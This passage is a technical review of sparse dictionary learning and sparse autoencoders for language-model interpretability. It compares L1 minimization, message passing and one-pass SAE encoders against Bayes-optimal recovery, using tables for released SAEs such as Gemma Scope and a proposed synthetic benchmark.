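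The limit on joint L1 learning also applies to this objective. With D fixed at the true dictionary, the volume term is constant and the objective reduces to weighted L1 minimization. If the row weights are nearly equal, as they would be for rows with the same distribution, the planted pair can be the minimum only where L1 minimization with the true dictionary succeeds. The volume term helps select the dictionary, but it does not widen the range of densities at which the codes can be recovered.

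*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) notes that global guarantees without assumptions about how the data arose exist only for new formulations, not for the standard objective. The paper builds on local conditions for that objective.

### Generalization bounds measure reconstruction

"Sample complexity" has a different meaning in another group of theorems, which bound how much worse a learned dictionary represents new vectors than the training vectors. This gap, called the generalization error, can be small even if the dictionary is wrong.

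Vainsencher, Mannor and Bruckstein (2010), in *The Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning*, consider vectors of length one and codes with L1 norm at most s. With high probability, the average error on new vectors exceeds the training error by at most about

    sqrt( M N × ln(4 s sqrt(P)) / (2P) )

for every dictionary with unit-length columns at once. After scaling to unit length, the true codes in the running example have an L1 norm of about 8. The bound falls below 1, the error of representing each vector by zero, only with about 2.7 million vectors. Bringing it down to 0.1 takes about 330 million.

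Sakata and Kabashima cite Vainsencher and colleagues for the claim that almost all dictionaries are learnable from on the order of NM vectors. But the cited theorems bound the representation error. They do not show that the learned dictionary equals the one that generated the data, or assume that such a dictionary exists.

Gribonval, Jenatton and colleagues (2013), in *Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning and other Matrix Factorizations*, prove bounds that shrink like sqrt(log P / P) for many penalties, including L1, limits on the number of nonzeros and nonnegativity constraints. Seibert, Kleinsteuber and colleagues (2014), in *On the Sample Complexity of Sparse Dictionary Learning*, give explicit constants. For an L1 penalty of weight one and vectors of length at most one, the cost per vector never exceeds 1/2, and in the running example their bound falls below 1/2 only at about 47 million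 vectors.

These bounds hold for any distribution of vectors and for the worst dictionary, so they are a poor guide to typical performance at small P. They guarantee that a learner that minimizes the training loss comes close to the lowest possible expected loss. With an L1 penalty, the dictionary with the lowest expected loss can differ from the true one, and training on more vectors does not remove the difference.

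## Where sparse autoencoders fall on the recovery diagram

A published SAE comes with the numbers needed to place it on the recovery diagram. M is the length of the activation vector, and N is the number of hidden units, which the SAE literature calls latents. The density rho is the average number of latents active on one vector (L0 in that literature) divided by N. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same correspondence and treats decoding an activation as a sparse recovery problem.

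Google's small open language model Gemma-2-2B has activation vectors with 2,304 entries. An SAE with 16,384 latents, 70 of them active, has alpha = 0.141 and rho = 0.0043. At this density the formula for the Donoho–Tanner threshold gives tau = 2.21 and alpha_L1 = 0.031. L1 minimization with the right dictionary therefore needs about 512 measurements to find the 70 active features, and the activation vector has 2,304. AMP with the posterior mean would need about 240 if the nonzero values were Gaussian.

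At this size, L1 minimization works up to about 490 active features. SAE codes are usually nonnegative, and an L1 method that uses this has a one-sided threshold, so about half as many zero entries exceed it. That raises the limit to about 640.

### Released SAEs

The table applies the same formula, without the sign constraint, to several released SAEs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists the active counts for Gemma Scope, a 2024 suite from Google. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) gives the widths for Gemma Scope 2, released in 2025. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) uses a Gemma Scope 2 SAE for Gemma 3 4B, with M = 2,560. The last two rows cover dictionaries that Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó analysed for cross-talk in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026).

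| SAE | M | N | Active | L1 limit on active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 2,304 | 16,384 | 82 | 490 |
| Gemma Scope, same layer, wider | 2,304 | 65,536 | 74 | 325 |
| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma 3 4B | 2,560 | 16,384 | several settings | 566 |
| Gemma Scope 2, same model, wider | 2,560 | 262,144 | several settings | 273 |
| Qwen Scope, Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 65,536 | several settings | 673 |
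| EleutherAI, Pythia-160m | 768 | 65,536 | 64 | 85 |

The Gemma Scope SAEs are far inside the region where L1 minimization succeeds. The Pythia SAE is much closer to the edge because its activation vectors are short.

The true number of features may be much larger than N, but the limit falls slowly as the number of features grows. With M = 2,304 and a million features, L1 minimization fails at about 190 active features. With a billion features it fails at about 90, which is still above the counts in the first two rows. For Pythia-160m, a million features would be enough to make L1 minimization fail, since the limit drops to about 54 and the SAE uses 64.

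*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) similarly estimates that, for a million concepts with 100 active at once, nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions, which is k ln(N/k) with a constant of one. The risk formula gives about 1,310 for L1 minimization. Both are well below 4,096, which the paper takes as a typical hidden size. A purely linear readout would need about 20,000. In the paper's controlled experiments, a standard LASSO solver given the true dictionary recovered the codes almost perfectly at every size tested.

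The number of training vectors is not a constraint under the ideal model either. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) trains some of its comparison SAEs on about 50 million activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. At a width of 16,384, the sample ratio is about 3,050, far above the minimum of 1.03 obtained by counting equations and unknowns.

For SAEs like these, the region where L1 minimization fails may therefore matter less than its error in the region where it succeeds. Suppose the features explain 80 percent of an activation's variance and Gaussian noise accounts for the other 20 percent, which is roughly the size of the reconstruction errors listed for the first SAE in the table. With 70 active features and Gaussian nonzero values, the fixed-point equations give an error of about 6.0 percent of the code's energy for the best LASSO and about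 2.0 percent for the posterior mean.

### The very sparse limit

The theory so far keeps rho fixed as N grows, so the number k of active features grows in proportion to N. In the table k is below a hundred at every width for which it is listed. Takeuchi (2024), in *Generalized Approximate Message-Passing for Compressed Sensing with Sublinear Sparsity*, studies a limit in which k grows more slowly, at most like a power of N smaller than one, and

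    M = delta × k ln(N/k)

To leading order, k ln(N/k) is the information needed to specify which k of N positions are active. The error per coefficient is no longer a useful measure because it goes to zero even for an estimator that is zero everywhere, so Takeuchi tracks the squared error summed over all coefficients.

The L1 constant, delta, follows from the risk formula. When rho is tiny, the best tau is large and satisfies rho ≈ 2 phi(tau)/tau³. The threshold alpha_L1 is then about rho × tau², and tau² approaches 2 ln(N/k). In the limit, L1 minimization therefore needs 2k ln(N/k) measurements, so delta is 2. At realistic sizes delta is still far below 2. It is 1.34 for 70 active features among 16,384, and 1.41 for 191 among a million.

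For the posterior mean, Takeuchi finds a sharp cutoff. Among so many zeros, the largest noise values reach a predictable height, and a nonzero coefficient below that height is lost among them, while the estimator finds any larger one exactly. State evolution becomes

    error_{t+1} = Avg[ U² if U² < 2 (sigma² + error_t) / delta, otherwise 0 ]

Here sigma² is the noise variance of one measurement. U is a nonzero value, scaled so that the average of U² is the variance the signal contributes to one measurement.

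If every nonzero has the same size u, the first pass starts from an error of u² and the cutoff is 2(sigma² + u²)/delta. If the cutoff is below u², the algorithm finds all the coefficients at once, and otherwise it finds none. Exact recovery therefore requires

    delta > 2 (1 + sigma²/u²)

Takeuchi proves that nonzeros of equal size are the worst case, so this constant is enough for any signal whose nonzeros are all at least u in size.

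Without noise the constant is 2 for both the posterior mean and L1 minimization, so in this limit they need the same number of measurements to recover equal-sized features. With noise, the recursion for soft thresholding gives the same transition, though this version is heuristic because Takeuchi's proof covers only the Bayesian denoiser. Soft thresholding also finds every coefficient above the cutoff, but it subtracts the threshold from each, which leaves a total error of 2 sigma²/(delta − 2). The LASSO therefore finds the right features at the same measurement ratio as the posterior mean but underestimates their sizes.

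In the example, M = 2,304 gives delta = 6.0. Under the 80 percent assumption, sigma² is a quarter of u², so the worst case needs 2.5.

The posterior mean does better when the nonzeros differ in size. For Gaussian nonzeros without noise, solving the recursion gives a constant of about 0.43. This doesn't match Takeuchi's description of his plot, in which the recursion with slight noise is still stuck at delta = 0.5. At the size of the SAE example, AMP needs 240 measurements, which gives a constant of about 0.63.

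A large hard region remains in this limit. For equal-sized nonzeros and little noise, the information-theoretic constant is 2/ln(1 + u²/sigma²). If the noise variance is a ten-thousandth of the signal's, this constant is about 0.22, while AMP needs a constant of 2.

Takeuchi also ran simulations at that noise level, with 16 Gaussian nonzeros among 65,536 coefficients. AMP with the posterior mean had the smallest error at every number of measurements. The LASSO solver was the worst of three methods near the transition, even with the best penalty weight for each setting. Its errors at larger M are partly due to slow convergence, since it had not reached the LASSO solution after 1,000 iterations. The limiting theory predicted the location of the transition reasonably well but not the size of the errors. According to Takeuchi, his formula for the error becomes a good approximation only at about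 N = 2^1000.

### Trained dictionaries are not random

All of these limits assume a dictionary with independent Gaussian entries. Borobia and colleagues tested how far released dictionaries depart from one by measuring cross-talk. When a linear readout estimates one feature, every other active feature leaks into the estimate. If the readout is calibrated to return each feature at its true size, the mean squared leakage is at least

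    (N − M) / (M (N − 1))

For the Gemma example this is 0.00037, so each active feature of size one adds interference of typical size 0.019 to the reading of any other feature. Together, 70 such features add about 0.16.

Borobia and colleagues divided the smallest cross-talk each dictionary allows by this floor. Random dictionaries of the same shapes gave ratios between 1.0000 and 1.0005. The 40 released matrices (24 SAE decoders and 16 projections inside a language model) gave ratios from 1.0055 to 1.2018. SAEs trained by the same recipe on a randomly initialised copy of one model stayed below 1.007, so the excess comes from what the language model learned.

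Layer 17 of Qwen3-8B has the largest ratio. A random dictionary with as many columns would have that much cross-talk if its vectors had about 3,440 entries instead of 4,096, which would lower the L1 limit from 673 active features to about 540. This conversion is rough because average cross-talk describes only the first pass of the algorithm, but a 20 percent excess clearly doesn't move these SAEs out of the region.

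The average can hide much worse problems. Borobia and colleagues construct a dictionary by repeating the same orthonormal basis several times. Its cross-talk ratio is exactly 1, yet no method can tell which copy of a column is active. They also compute a worst-case limit for linear probes, the number of active features at which at least one feature cannot always be detected correctly by any linear rule with a threshold. The released dictionaries reach this limit at 13 to 45 active features, 4 to 40 fewer than random dictionaries of the same shapes. The limit does not apply to L1 minimization.

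Networks may also store features in pairs that point in opposite directions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three features in two dimensions, where the second and third are opposite. When the features' true values are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0. L1 minimization would return the same code, since it fits the activation exactly and has a smaller sum than the true values.

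Cui and colleagues prove that recovery is exact when the features are extremely sparse, because two features are then almost never active together. The SAE in the example is not that sparse. If its 16,384 features formed 8,192 opposite pairs and were active independently, about one in seven activations would contain both members of some pair.

### Correlated and unequally frequent features

With a known random dictionary, the L1 limit depends only on how many features are active, so correlations between features and differences in their frequencies do not change it. But the number of active features can vary between tokens, and a few tokens could have several hundred even if the average is 82.

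Learning the dictionary is much more sensitive to how the features occur. If two features always appear together in fixed proportion, a single column along their sum fits the data exactly with one coefficient instead of two. Nested features, where one appears only when the other does, cause a similar problem. Suppose the two directions are orthogonal and each feature has strength 1 whenever it is active. When both are active, the true columns need two coefficients that add up to 2, while a unit-length column along the sum needs one coefficient of 1.41. Replacing the rarer feature's column with the sum therefore lowers both the L0 and L1 penalties.

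Rare features are hard to learn for the simpler reason that they appear in few training vectors. With 50 million training vectors, an average feature in the Gemma example is active about 214,000 times, but one that occurs once per million tokens is active only about 50 times. The overall sample ratio of 3,050 is a poor guide to how well such a feature can be learned.

### Reconstruction error is not Gaussian noise

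The comparison of 6.0 and 2.0 percent treated the SAE's entire reconstruction error as independent Gaussian noise. The independence assumption matters more than the Gaussian one, because the LASSO formula of Bayati and Montanari also holds for other noise distributions. Part of the error consists of features that the SAE missed, and their directions may overlap with columns it learned. Another part comes from the SAE's own shrinkage, which a better estimator would avoid, so the assumed noise level is probably too high.

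The size of the error also depends on whether it includes the few activation vectors that are far longer than the rest. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* computes errors with and without these vectors. The two figures differ by about 25 percent for the layer 12 Gemma Scope SAEs and by 4 to 6 percent at layers 6 and 22. A single noise variance Delta for all tokens therefore describes the error only crudely.

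### The true number of features is unknown

The person training an SAE chooses its width, which need not match the number of features in the network, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out. Some of the latents may also go unused. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports that only 22 percent of the latents in one SAE with 65,536 latents ever fired on its evaluation data, compared with 90 percent in another SAE of the same width with a different activation rule. Counting only the latents that fired in the first SAE would reduce N to about 14,400 and raise the L1 limit from 325 to about 510. Dead latents also affect the cross-talk figures, and Borobia and colleagues name this as an unresolved weakness of their measurements.

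Theory puts only a weak upper limit on the number of features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that a layer can represent a number of features exponential in its number of neurons, even if later layers must read them linearly.

A trained network may store far fewer features. In the toy models of *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), a network represents all its features only above a critical width, which grows with the number of features active at once. This width matches the one below which a single thresholding step can no longer decode a fixed dictionary. If language models behave in the same way, one step can decode the features they fully represent, which would place them well inside the L1 region.

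The active count also depends on the SAE. In some designs the person training the SAE sets the count directly, and a dictionary of the wrong size distorts it. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) assumes that each activation is an exact combination of at most K features and that these features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. Under these assumptions, a dictionary that no other dictionary beats on both size and description length either equals the true one or needs at least 2K active features on some input.

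The table therefore shows where the SAE's code falls on the diagram, and the network's features may fall elsewhere. If Gemma-2-2B had a million features and a token activated 250 of them, L1 minimization would fail on that token even with the true dictionary, but an SAE trained to keep 82 latents active would still appear well inside the region where L1 minimization succeeds.

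## What sparse autoencoder training loses against Bayes-optimal inference

A trained SAE falls short of the Bayes-optimal estimator because of its penalty, its one-pass encoder, the number of active latents it assumes, and the way it learns its dictionary. In the Gemma-sized example with 70 active features, the posterior mean has an error of about 2 percent of the code's energy, and the best LASSO has about 6 percent. A one-pass ReLU encoder has about 19 percent by the calculation below, even with the true dictionary. Experiments on planted features suggest that a poor training recipe can hurt performance more than the choice of penalty.

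### The penalty and the activation function

A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. The standard SAE uses it to map an activation vector y to a code z and a reconstruction y_hat:

    z = ReLU(W y + b),    y_hat = D z

Training chooses W, b and D to minimize the average of

    ||y − y_hat||² + lambda × (z_1 + ... + z_N)

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* interprets the second term as a budget on total activation that the latents compete for. The columns of D have a fixed length, as in joint L1 learning.

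If a single feature is active with strength a, the loss is (a − z)² + lambda × z, which is smallest at z = a − lambda/2. The encoder can produce this value by projecting y onto the feature's column and setting the bias to −lambda/2. A ReLU unit trained with an L1 penalty therefore computes the positive half of soft thresholding, with lambda/2 as both the cutoff and the amount subtracted.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, list several units that avoid this shrinkage:

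- A JumpReLU unit applies the positive half of hard thresholding.
- A gated unit decides separately whether a latent is active and how large its value is.
- A TopK unit keeps the K largest readings for each input.

The table matches each unit to a thresholding rule and gives the rule's error in the scalar example (density 0.1, noise variance 0.04), computed by numerical integration. As before, codes can be positive or negative.

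| Unit | Thresholding rule | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | Soft, best cutoff | 0.0109 |
| JumpReLU | Hard, best cutoff | 0.0096 |
| Gated | Hard selection, then rescaling | 0.0094 |
| TopK, keeping 100 of 1,000 | Hard, with the cutoff set by the count | 0.0136 |
| TopK, keeping 62 of 1,000 | The same | 0.0096 |
| None of these | Posterior mean | 0.0080 |

Replacing soft with hard thresholding closes a little under half the gap to the posterior mean. The best hard threshold keeps a reading r when the posterior mean exceeds r/2, because r is then a better estimate than zero. No unit in the table reproduces the posterior mean's smooth rise between zero and r.

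In trained SAEs, the effect of the penalty depends on the rest of the training setup. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* reports tests on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso with 16,384 known features. Its main score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which matches learned columns to true ones and averages their alignment, so 1 is perfect recovery. With 4,096 latents and 768-dimensional activations, JumpReLU scored 0.745 and ReLU with L1 scored 0.602. With 16,384 latents, JumpReLU scored 0.483 and ReLU with L1 scored 0.651. Half of the JumpReLU latents in that run were dead, meaning they never activated.

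### What a single pass cannot compute

*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) calls the SAE's one-pass encoding amortized sparse inference. The amortization gap is the difference in quality between the encoder's code and the best sparse code, and it is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough. Because this gap is measured against the best sparse code rather than a posterior, the distance to the Bayes-optimal estimate also includes the loss from the penalty.

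O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt prove that a ReLU encoder always has such a gap when D has fewer rows than columns and the codes can have two or more nonzeros. Their argument needs only codes with one or two active features. Let P = W D, so that entry P_ji is the input to latent j when only feature i is active, with strength one. Exact recovery then imposes two conditions:

1. **One active feature.** Latent i must output one and all others zero, so P_ii = 1 and P_ji is zero or negative.
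2. **Two active features.** When i and j are both active with strength one, latent j must again output one, so P_jj + P_ji = 1.

Together these give P_ji = 0 for every pair j ≠ i, so P is the N by N identity matrix, which has rank N. But P is the product of an N by M matrix and an M by N matrix, so its rank is at most M. A bias doesn't help if strengths vary, because a latent that returns two different strengths exactly must have zero bias.

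The theorem requires exact recovery of every sparse code, so it does not establish how large the gap is. O'Neill and colleagues note that earlier papers proved ReLU autoencoders recover most randomly drawn codes if training starts near the true dictionary.

A second result compares the encoder with the posterior itself. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* considers features that are either on or off, observed in Gaussian noise of variance one. For two features, let a_i be the log-odds that feature i is on, from its own projection d_i · y and its prior. The exact log-odds of feature 1 are

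    a_1 + ln[ (1 + exp(a_2 − d_1 · d_2)) / (1 + exp(a_2)) ]

If feature 2 is unlikely, the second term is close to zero. If feature 2 is almost certainly on, the term approaches −d_1 · d_2, which removes the part of feature 1's evidence that comes from the overlap between the columns. This is called explaining away. How much to subtract depends on a second projection of y, so no function of one fixed projection can compute the exact probability. The paper proves the same for any number of features, provided the feature's column overlaps with some other column not parallel to it. The result covers ReLU, JumpReLU and BatchTopK units, and gated units that share weights. It does not apply to TopK, because each latent's output depends on the readings of all the others.

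In the paper's example, rain or a sprinkler can wet a lawn, but only rain can wet the roof. Each cause has a prior probability of 0.1. When the lawn is wet and the evidence from the roof is ambiguous, the exact probability that the sprinkler was on is 0.292. When the roof is also clearly wet, that probability falls to 0.033. The best single-projection encoder gives 0.139 and 0.064 for these two cases, so its estimate depends too weakly on the evidence from the roof.

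### How much one pass costs

With a random dictionary we can calculate the average cost. A latent's reading is a linear projection of y, and the other active features act as noise in it. The best projection can use only their variance, so the effective noise solves the posterior-mean equation for a Gaussian signal of variance rho:

    alpha × v = Delta + rho × v / (rho + v)

In the Gemma-sized example, where the features explain 80 percent of the variance, this gives v = 0.035. Iterating with the posterior mean removes nearly all the interference and ends at v = 0.008. The resulting errors, with the true dictionary and each rule at its best cutoff, are:

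| Estimator | Error, percent of the code's energy |
|---|---|
| Posterior mean, iterated | 2.0 |
| LASSO, iterated | 6.0 |
| One pass, posterior mean of each reading | 11 |
| One pass, hard thresholding (JumpReLU) | 13 |
| One pass, soft thresholding (ReLU) | 19 |

Even with the ideal activation function, a one-pass encoder has nearly twice the error of the LASSO. The one-pass encoder accounts for more of the loss than the L1 penalty does, but how much more depends on which we change first. Starting from the ReLU encoder, iterating removes 13 points and then replacing the L1 penalty removes 4. In the other order, a better activation function removes 8 points and then iterating removes 9.

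### Experiments on the amortization gap

O'Neill and colleagues tested four ways of computing codes on small synthetic problems, with 16 features, 8 measurements and exactly 3 active features per input:

- With the true codes available as training targets, an encoder with one wide hidden layer reached an MCC about 0.1 higher than the SAE encoder. The gap was slightly larger with 1,000 features, 200 measurements and 20 active features.
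- With the true dictionary, the deeper encoder was nearly 10 percent better than the SAE. Starting from the SAE's code and optimizing it for each input did best.
- With neither, sparse coding, which solves an L1-penalized problem for every input, beat the other methods by over 10 percent in predicting the codes.

Sparse coding may lead partly because a ReLU encoder cannot return negative values. The paper draws nonzero values from a standard normal distribution, so half are negative. The deeper encoder also ends in a ReLU, so this limitation does not explain its lead over the SAE.

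On activations from the language model GPT-2 Small, the results were less clear. The deeper encoder reconstructed the activations better than the SAE while using fewer active latents, and its latents scored higher on an automated interpretability test (a median of 0.83, compared with about 0.6). Iterative sparse coding had a larger reconstruction error than the SAE, and its latents were no easier to interpret. O'Neill and colleagues attribute this to not having optimized their implementation for that scale.

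BeFOND, the method proposed in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, has no encoder at all. It treats each feature as on or off, with prior probability pi_i, and looks for probabilities r_i that satisfy

    logit(r_i) = logit(pi_i) + d_i · y − ||d_i||²/2 − sum over j ≠ i of (d_i · d_j) r_j

where logit(r) = ln(r/(1 − r)) and the noise has variance one. Each step recomputes the right-hand side with the current r. The last sum performs the explaining away, since a feature that is probably on lowers the log-odds of every feature whose column overlaps positively with its own.

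These equations treat the features as independent given y and lack AMP's correction term, so their solution differs from the exact posterior. In the lawn example, BeFOND puts the sprinkler's probability at 0.229 and 0.020, where the exact values are 0.292 and 0.033. Its average divergence from the exact posterior is 0.0085 nats, against 0.0216 for the best single-projection encoder. The equations have a unique solution if all columns are shorter than twice the noise standard deviation. For longer columns there can be several solutions, one for each competing explanation, much as AMP has several fixed points in the hard region.

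On SynthSAEBench, explaining away matters most when many features share few dimensions. As the activation vectors shrank from 768 to 256 dimensions, the MCC of BatchTopK SAEs fell from 0.73 to 0.49 and that of JumpReLU SAEs from 0.74 to 0.56. At 256 dimensions, BeFOND scored 0.69 with suppression between overlapping features and 0.28 without any interaction. The L1 limit for 16,384 random columns in 256 dimensions is about 30 active features, or 35 for nonnegative codes. BeFOND finds about 36 active features per input when it has a latent for each, so this test is probably close to the limit.

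### Assuming the wrong number of active features

The person training a TopK SAE chooses the number of active latents, K, directly. With an L1 penalty, lambda determines that number indirectly. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) tested the effect of the number of active latents on a toy model with 11 active features on average. An SAE trained with 11 active latents learned the true features exactly. With 5, the SAE mixed correlated features together, and every latent was affected. With 18, it also mixed features, but many of its latents were still correct.

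A short calculation shows where the mixing comes from. Suppose feature 2 is active on a fraction p of all inputs and on a fraction q of the inputs that contain feature 1, always with strength one. If K is too small for both to have a latent, feature 1's column has to represent the average of what remains. Once a bias has absorbed the overall mean of feature 2, that average is

    d_1 + (q − p) × d_2

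The learned column tilts toward feature 2 if the two features tend to occur together and away from it if they tend to exclude each other. With q = 0.5, p = 0.1 and orthogonal columns, the tilt is 22 degrees. *Sparse but Wrong* found both kinds of tilt with a target of 1.8 active latents, although the true number was 2.

Bayesian estimators tolerate a wrong density much better than methods with a fixed K, because a prior only weights the possible codes and strong evidence can override it. A fixed K excludes every code with more than K nonzeros, whatever the evidence. If K is too large, the true code remains available, but so do many wrong ones. The same asymmetry appeared in L0-penalized dictionary learning.

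Setting K to the true number of active features can also give poor estimates of the code. In the one-pass calculation for the Gemma-sized example, K = 70 gives an error of 25 percent because 30 of the 70 latents it keeps are false positives, while K = 35 gives an error of 13 percent. Many Gaussian nonzero values are too small for a single pass to distinguish from interference. The K that yields the right dictionary may therefore differ from the K that yields the best codes.

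Nobody knows the true number of active features in real language models. The BeFOND experiments also trained BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and chose the target number of active latents by how well single latents predicted known concepts. The best targets were 400 for a dictionary of 16,384 latents and 800 for one of 524,288, far above the 70 to 80 common in released SAEs. At the larger dictionary size, L1 minimization with a random dictionary fails above about 210 active features, or about 240 with nonnegative codes. BeFOND avoids fixing the count by learning the prior, moving each pi_i toward the average of r_i over the data. This update has the same fixed point as the EM rule for the density.

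### Learning the dictionary

Cui and colleagues study an SAE with unlimited data and perfect optimization. It uses the same weights to encode and decode and has no bias or L1 penalty, so any shrinkage they find comes from the encoder. They prove that the true dictionary D minimizes the reconstruction loss if its columns that share dimensions form opposite pairs or regular polygons. For a true code x, the SAE with this dictionary returns ReLU(DᵀDx), which can be far from x.

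In one example from Cui and colleagues, three columns lie in the plane at 120 degrees to each other, with true strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. L1 minimization would return 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which fits the activation exactly. If each feature were active 10 percent of the time, with strengths uniform between 0 and 1, the posterior mean would be about 0.42, 0.22 and 0.02. None of these estimates is close to the true strengths. The three columns add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves the activation unchanged. Some of the failure they describe therefore comes from missing information, which no estimator can recover.

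They also explain why training doesn't penalize such errors. Let e be the difference between the true code and the SAE's code. At the true dictionary the reconstruction loss is ||D e||², so errors that cancel in the activation cost nothing, whereas the error in the code is ||e||². The difference between the two is

    eᵀ (Dᵀ D − I) e

The proposed remedy, the reweighted SAE, multiplies each coordinate of the reconstruction error by a weight before squaring. The weights are larger for coordinates that mostly carry one feature than for those that many features share. Because the true features are unknown in practice, Cui and colleagues set the weights using each coordinate's variance instead.

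With 200 synthetic features in 20 dimensions, the reweighted SAE recovered the code more accurately than a standard one when features were often active, and its reconstruction error was similar. Across the 12 layers of the language model Pythia-160M, it raised an automated interpretability score by an average of 3.8 points. This score measures how well a language model can predict when a latent is active from a written description, so it is only indirect evidence of recovery. The theory compares the two losses at the true dictionary but does not show that the minimum of the weighted loss has a smaller code error.

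Rare features also learn slowly in training. A column receives a gradient only from inputs on which its feature is active, so its error shrinks at a rate proportional to the feature's frequency. SynthSAEBench frequencies range from 0.0005 to 0.4. For this range, the bound in the BeFOND paper implies that the slowest direction of plain gradient descent takes at least 800 times as long as the fastest. For Adam, which many SAEs use, an idealized version of the bound gives a factor of at least 28. BeFOND uses natural gradients, which rescale each update by the feature's expected activity and remove most of this difference.

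The table shows results on SynthSAEBench with 768 dimensions and one latent for each of the 16,384 features. The F1 score, computed here for the rarest quarter of the features, combines precision and recall in detecting when a feature is active. Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries of increasing size. Matching pursuit picks features one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. The mean-field method infers on/off features by iteration, like BeFOND, but learns its dictionary with Adam.

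| Method | Passes | MCC | F1, rare features | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | One | 0.651 | 0.524 | 149 |
| BatchTopK | One | 0.536 | 0.298 | 1,672 |
| BatchTopK, improved training | One | 0.812 | 0.585 | 504 |
| JumpReLU | One | 0.483 | 0.187 | 8,092 |
| JumpReLU, improved training | One | 0.861 | 0.729 | 367 |
| Matryoshka | One | 0.583 | 0.405 | 5,159 |
| Matryoshka, improved training | One | 0.841 | 0.846 | 495 |
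| Mean-field with Adam | Several | 0.784 | 0.726 | 570 |
| Matching pursuit | Several | 0.813 | 0.824 | 2 |
| BeFOND | Several | 0.898 | 0.952 | 0 or 1 |

The improved recipes revive or protect inactive latents, reduce the learning rate toward the end and use a different target for the number of active latents. Without changing the unit or the encoder, they raised the MCC of JumpReLU by 0.38, more than twice the largest difference between penalties under the standard recipes. With the better training, one-pass JumpReLU SAEs had a higher MCC than two of the three iterative methods. BeFOND still led on every measure, but its developers tuned it, and the improved SAEs were trained only once each.

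Other results also point to the dictionary as a source of the loss. Barin-Pacela and colleagues, whose LASSO solver did almost perfectly with the true dictionary, also ran an iterative solver on dictionaries that SAEs had learned. According to the BeFOND paper, this did not close the gap in feature recovery. According to the same paper, Sun, Wang and Hu (2026) found that refining the codes of BatchTopK SAEs improved reconstruction but barely changed how well latents predicted concepts. However, each dictionary update during training uses the inferred codes, so a poor encoder may cause some of the errors in the learned dictionary.

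On Gemma-2-2B, BeFOND was better than the SAEs at changing one attribute of a represented entity while leaving others intact (0.827 against 0.748 for BatchTopK, with 524,288 latents). It also predicted concepts slightly better from single latents (0.789 against 0.774), but its training took 12 to 14 times as long. Gemma's true features are unknown, so neither score measures how far BeFOND is from the best possible recovery.

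### A Bayes-optimal benchmark

Apart from the two-feature lawn example, none of the SAE papers above compares a trained SAE with the Bayes-optimal error on planted data. SynthSAEBench provides planted features but no Bayes-optimal score for comparison, so those experiments don't show whether BeFOND's MCC of 0.898 is close to the best achievable.

This kind of benchmark would be feasible for data that match the theory. One would draw a random dictionary the size of the one in the Gemma example, then generate tens of millions of activation vectors from Bernoulli–Gaussian codes with about 70 active features, plus Gaussian noise. If the dictionary is known, state evolution gives the Bayes-optimal error, and AMP with the posterior mean should attain it. For nonnegative codes, only the prior in the formula changes.

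No exact formula gives the Bayes-optimal error when the dictionary is unknown, but with this much data the known-dictionary error is a good approximation for common features. In the Gemma example, if the codes are known, the remaining uncertainty about an average feature's column is about 0.01% of the column's energy. For a feature that is active only 50 times, the uncertainty is about 25%, so even a Bayes-optimal learner would have noticeably higher error than the known-dictionary formula gives.

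The experiment would then compare the Bayes-optimal error with five others on the same data:

1. the LASSO with the true dictionary;
2. the best one-pass encoder for each activation function, with the true dictionary;
3. the same encoders with the number of active latents set too low and too high;
4. trained SAEs with the same activation functions;
5. AMP with the posterior mean, using the dictionaries that those SAEs learned.

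The L1 penalty would be the main source of loss if the error of an L1-trained SAE were close to that of the LASSO with the true dictionary, and if replacing soft thresholding with the posterior mean removed most of the excess error. The calculation for 70 active features makes this unlikely, because the best one-pass encoder has an error of 11 percent and the LASSO has an error of only 6 percent. If the fifth error stayed high, the learned dictionary would be the main source of loss.

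How much an encoder loses by working in one pass should depend on how much of the activation's variance the features explain. Iterating can remove interference from other features, but not the noise. Removing all the interference lowers the effective noise by a factor of five when features explain 80 percent of the variance, but by only 20 percent when they explain 20 percent. In the second case, an encoder loses little by working in one pass, and the penalty accounts for more of the remaining error.
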